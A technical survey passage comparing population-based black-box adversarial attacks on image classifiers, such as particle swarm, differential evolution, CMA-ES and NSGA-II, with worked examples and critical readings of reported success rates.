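In particle swarm optimisation, each individual is a particle with a position and a velocity. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, built an attack called AdversarialPSO in which a particle's position is a complete altered image. The fitness of an altered image x′ is

fitness = |p₀ − p₁| − (c/n) · ‖x − x′‖₂

where p₀ and p₁ are the network's probabilities for the original class before and after the change, n is the number of colour values and c sets the penalty for large changes. In the standard method, every particle then moves as follows:

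v_i ← w·v_i + c₁r₁(p_g − x_i) + c₂r₂(p_i − x_i)

x_i ← x_i + v_i

Here p_g is the best position any particle has found, and p_i is the best position particle i has found. The inertia w keeps part of the old velocity, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights, and r₁ and r₂ are newly drawn random numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose one colour value of a particle is 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, with velocity 0.01. The swarm's best position has 0.55 there and the particle's own best has 0.50. With w = 0.8, c₁ = 2, c₂ = 0.5, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.4, the new velocity is 0.008 + 0.030 − 0.004 = 0.034. AdversarialPSO uses only the sign of this number. Because the sign is positive, it raises the value by a random fraction of a step size, which starts at 0.05 on CIFAR-10, and then clips the result to the perturbation limit.

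The CIFAR-10 attack used ten particles. It also tested the centre of the swarm and a single step from the original image towards the best position, so each iteration took about 12 queries. Once the attack succeeded, it used further queries to shrink the perturbation.

AdversarialPSO made an undefended network misclassify 99.6% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that it had classified correctly, using an average of 1,224 queries and about eight seconds per image on a laptop processor. It made Inception v3 misclassify 82% of 150 ImageNet images, using an average of 2,833 queries and about five minutes per image.

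These success rates don't belong to any fixed perturbation budget. The limit starts at 0.05, or 12.75/255, but the attack doubles it whenever five iterations pass without progress. Two doublings bring it to 51/255, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Mosli and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed limit on 100 CIFAR-10 images, which gives a better idea of the attack's strength:

| Particles | Limit per colour value | Success rate | Average queries |
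|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 (38/255) | 63% | 215 |
| 50 | 0.15 (38/255) | 90% | 912 |
| 100 | 0.15 (38/255) | 96% | 1,618 |
| 100 | 0.10 (25.5/255) | 90% | 2,184 |
| 100 | 0.075 (19/255) | 83% | 2,764 |

Larger swarms succeeded more often but used more queries, and success fell as the perturbation limit tightened. Even the tightest limit is more than twice 8/255. Mosli and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained networks, so we cannot predict from their results how a particle swarm would do against one.

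### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

For each member of the population, called the target, differential evolution picks three other members a, b and c at random and forms a mutant:

v = a + F(b − c)

F is a constant, often 0.5. Crossover then builds a trial candidate by taking some components from the mutant and the rest from the target. The trial replaces the target if it scores better. The step sizes adjust automatically because the differences b − c shrink as the population converges.

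The best-known use of differential evolution on images is the one-pixel attack, introduced in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains that each candidate consists of five numbers, the pixel's two coordinates and its three colour values, and that the population has 400 candidates. Each generation therefore takes 400 queries. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), the search minimises the fitness, which is the network's output for the correct class.

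A small example shows one full generation. Take a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels, so that a candidate needs only three numbers: column, row and brightness. The network has two classes, and the attack succeeds when the probability of the correct class drops below 0.5. The population has four members:

- A = (4, 20, 200), with probability 0.80
- B = (10, 12, 40), with probability 0.70
- C = (18, 10, 250), with probability 0.55
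- D = (26, 24, 100), with probability 0.90

With F = 0.5, the generation might go like this:

| Target | Mutant | Trial after crossover | Probability, target → trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C + 0.5(B − D) = (10, 4, 220) | (10, 4, 200) | 0.80 → 0.85 | Keep A |
| B | C + 0.5(A − D) = (7, 8, 300), clipped to (7, 8, 255) | (7, 12, 255) | 0.70 → 0.60 | Replace B |
| C | B + 0.5(A − D) = (−1, 10, 90), clipped to (0, 10, 90) | (18, 10, 90) | 0.55 → 0.75 | Keep C |
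| D | C + 0.5(B − A) = (21, 6, 170) | (21, 6, 100) | 0.90 → 0.45 | Replace D, misclassified |

The generation used four queries. The trial for B took its column and brightness from the mutant and its row from B. D was the worst candidate, but its trial succeeded because the mutant started from C, the best.

Su and colleagues changed the network's classification of 68.36% of images in the competition site Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and of 16.04% of ImageNet images. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives much lower rates for the original CIFAR-10 test set, between 22.6% and 35.2% depending on the network. All of these networks were undefended.

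The search also takes many evaluations for so small a problem. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) point out in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* that if each colour channel may take only its two extreme values, an ImageNet picture has 8 × 224² possible one-pixel changes, about 401,000. For CIFAR-10 the same count is 8,192, so an attacker could try every change with about as many evaluations as 20 generations of 400 candidates.

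A one-pixel attack, like Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search, limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so its results can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255. Differential evolution can also search for small changes to every pixel, but each candidate then needs 3,072 numbers for a 32×32 color image instead of five.

### Genetic algorithms

*GenAttack* (2018) introduced a genetic algorithm that evolves whole perturbed images. According to the summary in *BreakingBED* (2021), the algorithm creates its first population by adding uniform random noise to the original image, then scores each member by how far it advances the attack. The best members, called elites, pass unchanged to the next generation. Crossover combines two parents into a child, and mutation adds small random changes to some of the child's values.

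Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a plain attack of this type as a baseline in *MoCo-EA*. The population holds 30 perturbations, and fitness rises as the network's confidence in the correct class falls. The five best survive. To choose a parent, the attack draws three candidates at random and takes the fittest. Each pixel of a child comes from either parent with equal probability. With probability 0.2, the child then receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02ε. The attack runs for up to 1,000 generations at about 30 queries each.

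At the usual perturbation budgets, this baseline flipped 93.3% of the test images on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with an average of 12,329 queries, and 83.3% on an undefended ImageNet transformer, with an average of 16,446. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a test of only 30 images per dataset. Square Attack needed an average of 652 queries on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 at the same 4/255 budget.

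Crossover is the weak point because two successful perturbations may each depend on a pattern spread across many neighbouring pixels. A child that takes every other pixel from each parent can lose both patterns.

GenAttack reduces the number of values it searches and shrinks its mutations when progress stalls. When Mosli and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with a population of six and a limit of 30,000 queries, it succeeded on 74.7% of images with an average of 8,590 queries. In the same comparison, AdversarialPSO succeeded on 82% of images with an average of 2,833 queries. Neither result is for the standard budget.

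*GenAttack* also reports successful attacks on an ImageNet network with ensemble adversarial training, in which the training images include perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. This defence resists attacks transferred from other networks, but it is much weaker than PGD-based training when an attacker searches for perturbations using the defended network itself. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the attack would work on the networks on today's leaderboards.

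### Evolution strategies and consensus-based optimisation

Evolution strategies keep a probability distribution over perturbations, draw candidates from it and shift it towards the better ones, without crossing pairs of parents. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) tested several of these strategies in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*. They wrote the altered image as x + ε·tanh(τ) and searched freely over τ, since tanh lies between −1 and 1 and so no pixel can change by more than ε. They used the network's cross-entropy loss as the fitness.

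The simplest is the (1+1) evolution strategy, which has one parent and one child:

m′ = m + σX

Here m is the current solution, X is random noise and σ is the step size. If the child is at least as good as the parent, the child replaces the parent and σ doubles. Otherwise σ shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4). Four failures therefore undo the doubling from one success, and the step size settles where about one child in five is an improvement. Each generation uses one query. The accept-or-reject rule resembles Square Attack's, but the (1+1) strategy changes all its variables at once and adapts its step size to the results. Meunier and colleagues got better results drawing X from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional very large steps, than from a Gaussian.

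Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) learns which variables should change together. It draws λ candidates from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance σ²C, ranks them by fitness and moves m to a weighted average of the best. It then updates C to make steps in recently successful directions more likely. Each generation uses λ queries, and a common default is λ = 4 + 3 ln d for d variables, or about 30 for 7,500 variables.

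The covariance matrix is the main computational burden of CMA-ES. It has 3,072² entries, about 9.4 million, for a CIFAR-10 image. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image it has almost 23 billion, which would take about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Diagonal CMA-ES avoids this by learning one step size per variable and ignoring interactions between variables.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method that Moon and colleagues used as a baseline, update a mean μ from N random samples ξ_n:

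μ ← μ + (ησ/N) · Σ f(μ + σξ_n) · ξ_n

where f is the fitness and η is a step size. Samples that score well pull the mean towards themselves. Each step costs N queries.

Consensus-based optimisation works differently. It keeps a group of particles and computes a weighted average of their positions, the consensus point c:

c = Σ x_n·exp(−αf(x_n)) / Σ exp(−αf(x_n))

Here f is a loss to minimise, so particles with lower loss get more weight. Each particle then drifts towards c, with random noise added in proportion to its distance from c, so the particles explore widely at first and less as they move closer together. The method uses no gradients. Roith and colleagues used 50 particles but re-scored only ten per step, so each step took about ten queries.

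Roith and colleagues also prove a link between these methods and gradient attacks. They simplify the consensus method so that every particle is a fresh sample around c. For a smooth loss and infinitely many samples, both this version and NES take a gradient step of size τ, plus an error of order τ^(3/2). The two performed almost identically in targeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, averaging 1,833 and 1,823 queries, while the full consensus method averaged 494.

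Consensus-based optimisation lost that advantage on the harder problem of targeted attacks on Inception v3, where it averaged 14,478 queries, compared with 10,164 for NES, and failed about twice as often. Its performance also depended on the shape of the noise. When Roith and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with random squares like those of Square Attack, the untargeted version failed on 1.2% of Inception v3 images and averaged 227 queries, compared with 0.3% and 197 queries for Square Attack.

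### Why so many dimensions defeat the plain versions

Population methods rely on random variation to find useful directions, which becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image and its gradient has d entries of similar size. The effects of random changes then mostly cancel, as they do for squares with independent signs, and their total is typically only 1/√d of the largest possible change in the loss. That fraction is 1/55 for CIFAR-10 and 1/388 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture. The best of 500 random candidates typically does about three times better, which is still only about 5% of the possible change on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet.

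Recombination doesn't solve this problem, because every mutant a + F(b − c) lies in the space spanned by the existing population. With 500 candidates, that space has at most 499 of the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet input. Crossover can produce candidates outside it, but only by rearranging values that the population already has.

Tiling reduces the number of variables. The attacker divides the image into equal squares and applies the same change to every pixel in a square, separately for each colour channel. An Inception v3 image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, but with 50 tiles per side the attacker searches over only 7,500 variables. If the gradient is roughly constant within each tile, a random tiled perturbation achieves 1/87 of the best change instead of 1/518, six times as much. Tiling also shrinks the full covariance matrix of CMA-ES to about 56 million entries.

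Meunier and colleagues found that tiled noise can fool undefended networks with almost no searching. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, one tiled attack needed a median of two queries. The next table shows their results on an undefended Inception v3, with 50 tiles per side, a perturbation budget of 0.05 (12.75/255) and at most 10,000 queries per correctly classified image.

| Optimiser | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
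|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 259 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 191 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy noise | 97.3% | 510 | 63 |
| (1+1) strategy, Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 661 | 66 |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 699 | 149 |
| Independent random samples | 38.2% | 527 | 5 |
| Parsimonious attack, no tiles | 98.4% | 702 | 222 |

With 30 or 50 tiles per side, the CMA variants succeeded on 97.2% to 99.2% of images, compared with 76% to 79% for differential evolution. Meunier and colleagues suspect the tanh formula is part of the reason. The best perturbations lie at the edge of the budget, which tanh reaches only as τ goes to infinity, so methods that can quickly lengthen their steps have an advantage. Differential evolution can't easily do that, because its step size depends on how far apart the candidates already are.

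Differential evolution and independent sampling used the same tiles as CMA-ES but did much worse, so tiling alone isn't enough. Square Attack later exceeded all of these results.

The benefit of CMA-ES's extra complexity was clearest on targeted attacks, where it succeeded on every image with an average of 6,662 queries. The diagonal version succeeded on 94.0% of images, and the (1+1) strategy with Cauchy noise on 83.2%.

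### Seven optimisers without tiling

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, August 2026) compares seven population methods that treat every colour value as a separate variable. Five are a standard genetic algorithm, differential evolution and three versions of differential evolution that tune their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE). The other two are the grey wolf optimiser (GWO), which moves candidates towards an average based on the three best, and INFO, which uses weighted means of candidates. All ran with a software library's default settings, a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, which allows up to 250,000 queries per run.

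The targets were an undefended CIFAR-10 network and an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18. The reported CIFAR-10 success rates are consistent with a sample of 77 images, where one success is 1.30% and two are 2.60%. The ImageNet rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of 20 images, with each image changing the success rate by five percentage points.

The fitness adds the attack loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

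fitness = −log p − α‖δ‖₂²

At ε = 0.01, or 2.55/255, the optimisers almost always failed. None flipped any ImageNet image, and on CIFAR-10 they typically flipped between none and four of the 77. The next budget they tried was ε = 0.1, about 25/255, which is three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and six times the limit on ImageNet. The study has nothing in between, so it gives no result at either standard budget. At ε = 0.1 the success rates were:

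| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | Average first success, α = 0.1 | ImageNet, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.7% | 61.0% | 11.2 | 90% |
| Differential evolution | 28.6% | 59.7% | 14.9 | 80% |
| JADE | 27.3% | 50.6% | 8.9 | 80% |
| SHADE | 26.0% | 40.3% | 6.3 | 80% |
| SADE | 28.6% | 37.7% | 11.8 | 80% |
| GWO | 1.3% | 32.5% | 16.4 | 90% |
| INFO | 26.0% | 26.0% | 1.1 | 50% |

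Zarzecki and Arabas describe "first success" as a number of queries, but the values look like iteration counts. If they were queries, every success would fall within the first 500, before the search had generated any new candidates. It would then be hard to explain how the penalty α raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 25% to 61%.

Without the penalty, every successful CIFAR-10 attack first succeeded at iteration 1, at all three budgets, and the remaining 499 iterations flipped no further images. The random starting population was therefore almost enough by itself. The sizes of the successful perturbations support this. Uniform random noise within ±0.1 has a root-mean-square size of 0.1/√3, or 0.058, and the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations averaged 0.057. Those of GWO averaged 0.034, close to what averaging three random perturbations would give, which suggests that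 iteration 1 includes exactly one update.

The same holds at ε = 0.01 for every penalty up to α = 1. With stronger penalties at this ε, a few attacks succeeded only after dozens of iterations, so the search added just a few successes.

The penalty on large perturbations helped, which is surprising because it should make misclassification harder to reach. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that it draws the population towards perturbations that are both small and effective. A search that makes no progress for 499 iterations is poor evidence of what these algorithms can do. The plain genetic attack of Kim and colleagues caused 93.3% of its CIFAR-10 images to be misclassified with a third of the budget, and used on average a twentieth of the maximum number of queries. The tiled CMA-ES of Meunier and colleagues did the same to 80.4% of ImageNet images on Inception v3 within 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01,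 where all seven optimisers failed completely. The networks differ, but gaps this large suggest that tiling and well-chosen settings matter.

Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search many times on the same images with different random seeds, and the runs produced different perturbations of different quality. The loss therefore has many local optima, which helps explain why the problem is difficult and is the usual argument for using a population.

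### Results on adversarially trained networks

Few of these methods have results on adversarially trained networks. Meunier and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and attacked it with a perturbation limit of 8/256 and up to 20,000 queries per image. With 32 tiles per side, each tile covers one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, which is equivalent to no tiling.

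| Attack | 10 tiles per side | 20 tiles per side | 32 tiles per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 30.4% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 30.5% | 31.3% | 34.7% |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy noise | 29.5% | 30.5% | 31.7% |
| Bandits | 29.1% | 33.8% | 34.8% |

PGD with 20 steps succeeded on 36% of images, and the parsimonious attack, which uses local search, succeeded on 42%. CMA-ES did better than this short PGD run but worse than the parsimonious attack.

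The ranking of the optimisers also changed. On Inception v3, the full and diagonal versions of CMA-ES were within half a point of each other with 50 tiles. On the adversarially trained classifier, the full version was ahead by 5.5 points without tiling and by almost nine points with 20 tiles. The full version learns which variables should change together, and this seems to matter more once adversarial training has removed the easy perturbations.

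Coarse tiles also became a disadvantage. With ten tiles per side, CMA-ES averaged only 363 queries on the images it flipped, compared with 1,676 with 20 tiles, but its success rate was almost ten percentage points lower. The perturbations that still work on an adversarially trained network evidently need finer detail than large tiles allow. With 20 tiles, the average over all images would be about 12,600 queries if every failed attempt used its full allowance.

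Roith and colleagues tested consensus-based optimisation on an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far larger than on colour photographs. With a million queries spread over five runs, the attack left the network with 88.53% robust accuracy. Square Attack left it with 88.25% using the same number of queries, and PGD left it with 89.62%. Consensus-based optimisation therefore found perturbations that PGD missed, but Square Attack found slightly more. The main experiments include no adversarially trained CIFAR-10 or ImageNet network.

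### MoCo-EA: a population attack that uses gradients

MoCo-EA, the method that Kim and colleagues propose in place of their plain genetic attack, looks like a black-box method but isn't one. It keeps the population, the elites and the mutation, and replaces the pixel-by-pixel crossover. It connects two parents δ₁ and δ₂ with a curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)²δ₁ + 2(1 − t)t·δ_c + t²δ₂, for t between 0 and 1

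The control point δ_c starts halfway between the parents. The attack moves it by five gradient steps that raise the network's loss at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then picks the best point on each half of the curve as the two children. Those gradient steps make MoCo-EA a white-box attack, but it still searches for the perturbation itself, not for a sequence.

Using gradients greatly shortens the search, although each generation takes more computation. With a population of 30, a full generation takes 345 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward passes, compared with 30 forward passes for the plain version. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, MoCo-EA succeeded on every image after an average of 1.7 generations, while the plain version needed 368. Average running time fell from 29.4 to 6.1 seconds. One full generation still takes about seven times as much computation as PGD with 40 steps.

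Kim and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 released in 2019. Of the 8,703 test images it classified correctly, MoCo-EA flipped 40.5%, AutoAttack 40.3% and PGD 39.6%. MoCo-EA's lead over AutoAttack is about 17 images, and even that is doubtful. RobustBench lists a ResNet-50 from the same release, with the same clean accuracy of 87.03%, at 49.25% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore flipped 43.4% of the images that model classified correctly, more than any of the three attacks flipped in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

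On an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, MoCo-EA succeeded on 47% of images, compared with 38% for AutoAttack and 43% for an adaptive variant of AutoAttack. The test used only 100 images, and AutoAttack only matched the success rate of PGD, a much simpler related attack.

In another test on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues rounded every colour value to a multiple of 0.2 before it reached the network, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. MoCo-EA caused the network to misclassify 53.8% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 13.5% for PGD and none for AutoAttack. The rounding also disables the gradient steps in MoCo-EA's crossover, so its success probably comes from the random variation in its population. But AutoAttack's result of zero is hard to believe, since it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

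## Search that minimises the perturbation as well: NSGA-II and related methods

Most of the attacks described so far search for any misclassified image within a fixed perturbation limit. An attacker may also want the perturbation to be as small as possible, so that neither a person nor a detector notices it. Some attackers can alter only a small part of the input, which *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason to study sparse attacks, which change few pixels. Causing misclassification and keeping the perturbation small are conflicting aims, because misclassification is easier when more pixels change.

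An attack can pursue both misclassification and a small perturbation by using a single score that penalises large perturbations, as Zarzecki and Arabas did. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) does the same in a genetic algorithm for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that work on many images. The attacker then has to choose the size of the penalty before knowing how the two aims trade off. NSGA-II avoids that choice by keeping a set of solutions that balance the aims differently.

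### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose an attack scores five candidate perturbations on two objectives that it tries to minimise. The first is the number of changed pixels. The second is the gap between the network's confidence in its top class and in its second class, counted as negative once the top class is wrong.

| Candidate | Changed pixels | Confidence gap | Candidates that dominate it | Front |
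|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.60 | None | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0.30 | None | 1 |
| C | 8 | 0.20 | None | 1 |
| D | 22 | −0.40 | None | 1 |
| E | 10 | 0.40 | B and C | 2 |

One candidate dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on any other. B dominates E because it changes fewer pixels and leaves a smaller gap. A doesn't dominate E because A's gap is larger, and D doesn't because it changes more pixels. The candidates that no other dominates are the best available compromises, and their pairs of scores form the Pareto front.

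A penalised score would select only one of the five candidates, and which one depends on the penalty. If the score is the gap plus 0.1 per changed pixel, A has the best score, 0.80. At 0.06 per pixel B is best, and at 0.01 D is best. Only D fools the network, and any penalty above about 0.043 per pixel selects a candidate that doesn't.

### One generation of NSGA-II

Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed NSGA-II to find many points on the Pareto front in a single run. With a population of N, one generation works as follows:

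1. Choose parents through small tournaments. Draw two candidates at random and take the one in the better front. If both are in the same front, take the one with more space around it.
2. Make N offspring by crossover and mutation, and score each on both objectives.
3. Merge the parents and offspring into a pool of 2N.
4. Sort the pool into fronts. For each candidate, count how many others dominate it. Those with a count of zero form the first front. Set them aside, reduce the counts of the candidates they dominate, and put those that reach zero in the second front. Repeat until every candidate has a front.
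5. Fill the next generation with whole fronts, best first. If a front is too large for the remaining places, take its least crowded members.

Merging parents with offspring means that a good candidate survives until enough better ones replace it. The measure of space in steps 1 and 5 is the crowding distance. To calculate it, the algorithm sorts a front by each objective in turn and adds up the normalised distance between each candidate's two neighbours:

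d_i = Σ over objectives m of |f_m(next) − f_m(previous)| / (f_m(max) − f_m(min))

Candidates at either end of the front get an infinite distance, so the extremes survive first.

Suppose the next generation has room for three of the five candidates above. The first front has four members, so one must be dropped. A and D stay because they are at the ends. In the front, pixel counts span 20 and gaps span 1.00. B's neighbours are A and C, so its crowding distance is (8 − 2)/20 + (0.60 − 0.20)/1.00 = 0.70. C's neighbours are B and D, so its crowding distance is (22 − 6)/20 + (0.30 + 0.40)/1.00 = 1.50. C has the larger distance, so it takes the last place and B is dropped.

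The three survivors are a well-spread set of compromises, but they aren't ideal for an attacker. Two of them don't fool the network, and NSGA-II keeps A, which is far from fooling it, only because A changes so few pixels. The same procedure works for any two goals, and Sun and colleagues use it in a sequence search to trade robust accuracy against running time.

### The Delft comparison of five variants

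In *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) tested whether the second objective helps in practice. They compared five searches that produce new candidates in the same way but differ in which ones they keep. Each candidate is a list of pixels with their new colours. A variation step adds pixels to the list, deletes one, or changes colours with differential evolution's mutation formula.

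GADE, the single-objective version, keeps the candidates with the smallest confidence gap and ignores the number of pixels. The other four methods also minimise the pixel count. NSGA-II-DE selects candidates by Pareto front, then by crowding distance. NSGA-III-DE replaces the crowding distance with closeness to a set of evenly spread directions, and AGE-MOEA-DE first estimates the curvature of the front. MOEA/D-DE splits the problem into many single-objective ones, each with its own weighting of the two aims.

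The study attacked five ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152), all with the standard weights from the Keras library. None was adversarially trained. Each search used a population of 20 for at most 600 generations, or about 12,000 queries, and continued for 20 generations after its first success. The study used 150 images and ten repeats, with 37,500 runs in total.

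GADE was the fastest and succeeded significantly more often than the others. NSGA-II-DE made the smallest changes, with GADE second. MOEA/D-DE matched GADE's median success rate of 100% but changed by far the most pixels. It also took a long time to run despite needing fewer generations than the other multi-objective versions, because its selection step requires a lot of computation, which query counts don't measure.

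GADE's second place in sparsity probably comes from its encoding. Every search starts from lists of one or a few pixels and lengthens them gradually, so a search that stops soon after succeeding is unlikely to have changed many pixels.

Bartlett and colleagues then cleaned up the finished attacks. The clean-up picks a changed pixel at random and moves its colour back towards the original in steps for as long as the network stays wrong. For one picture, of a Welsh springer spaniel, the results were:

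| Variant | Pixels changed by the search | Pixels left after clean-up | Clean-up repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADE | 28 | 3 | 85 |
| NSGA-II-DE | 16 | 2 | 47 |
| NSGA-III-DE | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| AGE-MOEA-DE | 48 | 9 | 102 |
| MOEA/D-DE | 6,098 | 3 | 7,739 |

On this picture, the clean-up removed almost all of NSGA-II-DE's advantage over GADE. A fast single-objective search followed by a clean-up may therefore be nearly as good as optimising both objectives at once, although one picture is weak evidence. The study's text gives reductions of 42.86% in colour change and 40% in pixels, but these don't match the figures for this picture, where NSGA-II-DE's pixel count fell by 87.5%.

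The success rates are also likely to be higher than for typical images, because the team used only images that VGG-19 classified correctly with 80% to 90% confidence. They left out images with higher confidence partly because these might be hard to make the model misclassify. The study extends *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023), which found the same trade-off between speed and sparsity on 50 images.

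### Putting misclassification first

Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, changed the meaning of dominance to suit an attacker. In their attack, SA-MOO, one candidate dominates another in any of three cases:

- It fools the network and the other doesn't.
- Both fool the network, and it has the smaller l2 norm.
- Neither fools the network, and it has the lower loss.

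With the confidence gap as the loss, this rule ranks the five candidates above in the order D, C, B, E, A. It places one of any two candidates ahead of the other unless they tie exactly, so a front rarely holds more than one candidate and the search doesn't keep a range of trade-offs between loss and perturbation size. In effect, the search minimises the loss until the network misclassifies the image, and only then shrinks the perturbation.

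SA-MOO is a score-based attack. It adds −1, 0 or +1 to each colour value of the chosen pixels, where colour values range from 0 to 1. Since the result has to stay in that range, every value it changes ends up at 0 or 1 (0 or 255 in an 8-bit image). Adding 0 more often reduces both the l2 norm of the perturbation and the number of changed pixels.

Williams and Li tested the attack on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images per network, with 1,000 queries and at most 24 changed pixels. Two of the networks were adversarially trained. For comparison, they ran the same attack with ordinary dominance. They also ran *Sparse-RS* (2020), a random-search attack on a fixed number of pixels, adapted to use their new rule. The table shows success rates.

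| Attack | Ordinary network | First adversarially trained network | Second adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: SA-MOO | 91.5% | 84.4% | 76.9% |
| Untargeted: ordinary dominance | 87.3% | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| Untargeted: adapted Sparse-RS | 90.1% | 83.5% | 76.1% |
| Targeted: SA-MOO | 86.5% | 44.2% | 39.1% |
| Targeted: ordinary dominance | 9.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Targeted: adapted Sparse-RS | 84.4% | 44.2% | 39.1% |

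Some of the published captions swap the labels for these results, but the discussion in the paper makes clear which is which.

The new rule matters most for targeted attacks, where ordinary dominance fails on more than 90% of attempts. This is probably because the population has only two members, and a candidate with a tiny perturbation can hold one of the two places indefinitely without getting closer to the target class.

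The evolutionary part of the method contributes much less. Random search with the same rule succeeded almost as often, and removing crossover made no difference to SA-MOO. The population method did find sparser perturbations, changing an average of 15.0 pixels in untargeted attacks on the first adversarially trained network, compared with 21.1 for the adapted Sparse-RS. Williams and Li also report an average l2 norm of 8.00 for those perturbations, but 15 pixels can't produce a norm above about 6.7 on this scale, so the published values may be squared norms.

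SA-MOO also beat three white-box sparse attacks on that network. The best of the three, SAPF, succeeded on 49.2% of images and changed an average of 58 pixels. These attacks normally use many more evaluations than the 1,000 allowed here, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they perform with their usual number.

On ImageNet, with 5,000 queries and at most 150 changed pixels, SA-MOO made each of two adversarially trained networks misclassify 99.2% of the images it had classified correctly. For two ordinary networks, the rates were 97.6% and 98.2%. Adversarial training therefore gave no visible protection against this kind of perturbation on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it helped mainly against targeted attacks.

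### Working backwards from a misclassified image

SparseEvo applies a similar priority when the attacker sees only the network's predicted class. The attack, described in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Vo, 2023), starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and restores as many pixels as possible to their colours in the original image. The starting image is the original with heavy salt-and-pepper noise in an untargeted attack, and a photograph from the target class in a targeted attack.

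A candidate has one bit per pixel, where 1 means that the pixel keeps the colour of the starting image and 0 means that it returns to the original. Its fitness, which the search minimises, is

fitness = ‖x − x′‖₂ if the network still gives a suitable wrong answer, and infinity otherwise

The search therefore discards any candidate that no longer fools the network, however small its perturbation. This is a single-objective search because it minimises only the size of the perturbation and treats misclassification as a condition.

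Each step first mixes two random members of the population bit by bit, then keeps only the 1s that the mixture shares with the best candidate. In a six-pixel image, suppose the best candidate is 110101 and the mixture is 101101. The offspring is 100101, which changes three pixels instead of four. Mutation then sets some of the remaining 1s to 0. One query evaluates the mutated offspring, which replaces the worst member of the population if it is fitter.

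Vo tested SparseEvo on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 adversarially trained with PGD, which had 83.87% clean accuracy. With 200 queries, SparseEvo did about as well as Pointwise, an earlier attack that restores pixels greedily. With 500 queries, it outperformed Pointwise and came close to PGD₀, a white-box version of PGD that limits the number of changed pixels. Vo reports these success rates only as curves. On an undefended ResNet-18, SparseEvo had a 99.2% success rate with 500 queries and changed a median of about five pixels.

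A later rerun by Zhou and colleagues was less favourable to SparseEvo. With 500 queries each on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SparseEvo changed a median of 2.15% of the pixels (22 pixels) and Pointwise changed 0.59% (six pixels). SparseEvo was still far better in targeted attacks, where it changed 1.81% of the pixels after 2,000 queries, compared with 22.4% for Pointwise.

Zhou and colleagues' RLGPA trains a small network during the attack to decide how many pixels to restore at once and in what order. It reached 0.26% changed pixels in the untargeted test and 0.85% in the targeted one. With only 1,000 queries, however, SparseEvo was the stronger targeted attack, bringing 90% of images below 5% changed pixels, compared with 24% for RLGPA.

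Vo's thesis also introduces BruSLeAttack, for attackers who can see class scores. It uses the results of earlier queries to estimate which pixels matter most. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) treats it as the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks.

### Why changed pixels don't convert into robust accuracy at ε

An attack limited to 24 pixels and an attack limited to 8/255 search different sets of images. Changing one pixel from 100 to 255 is allowed under the 24-pixel limit, but the change is almost 20 times larger than 8/255 allows. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one stays within 8/255 but changes all 1,024 pixels. Neither set contains the other, so success under one limit does not imply success under the other.

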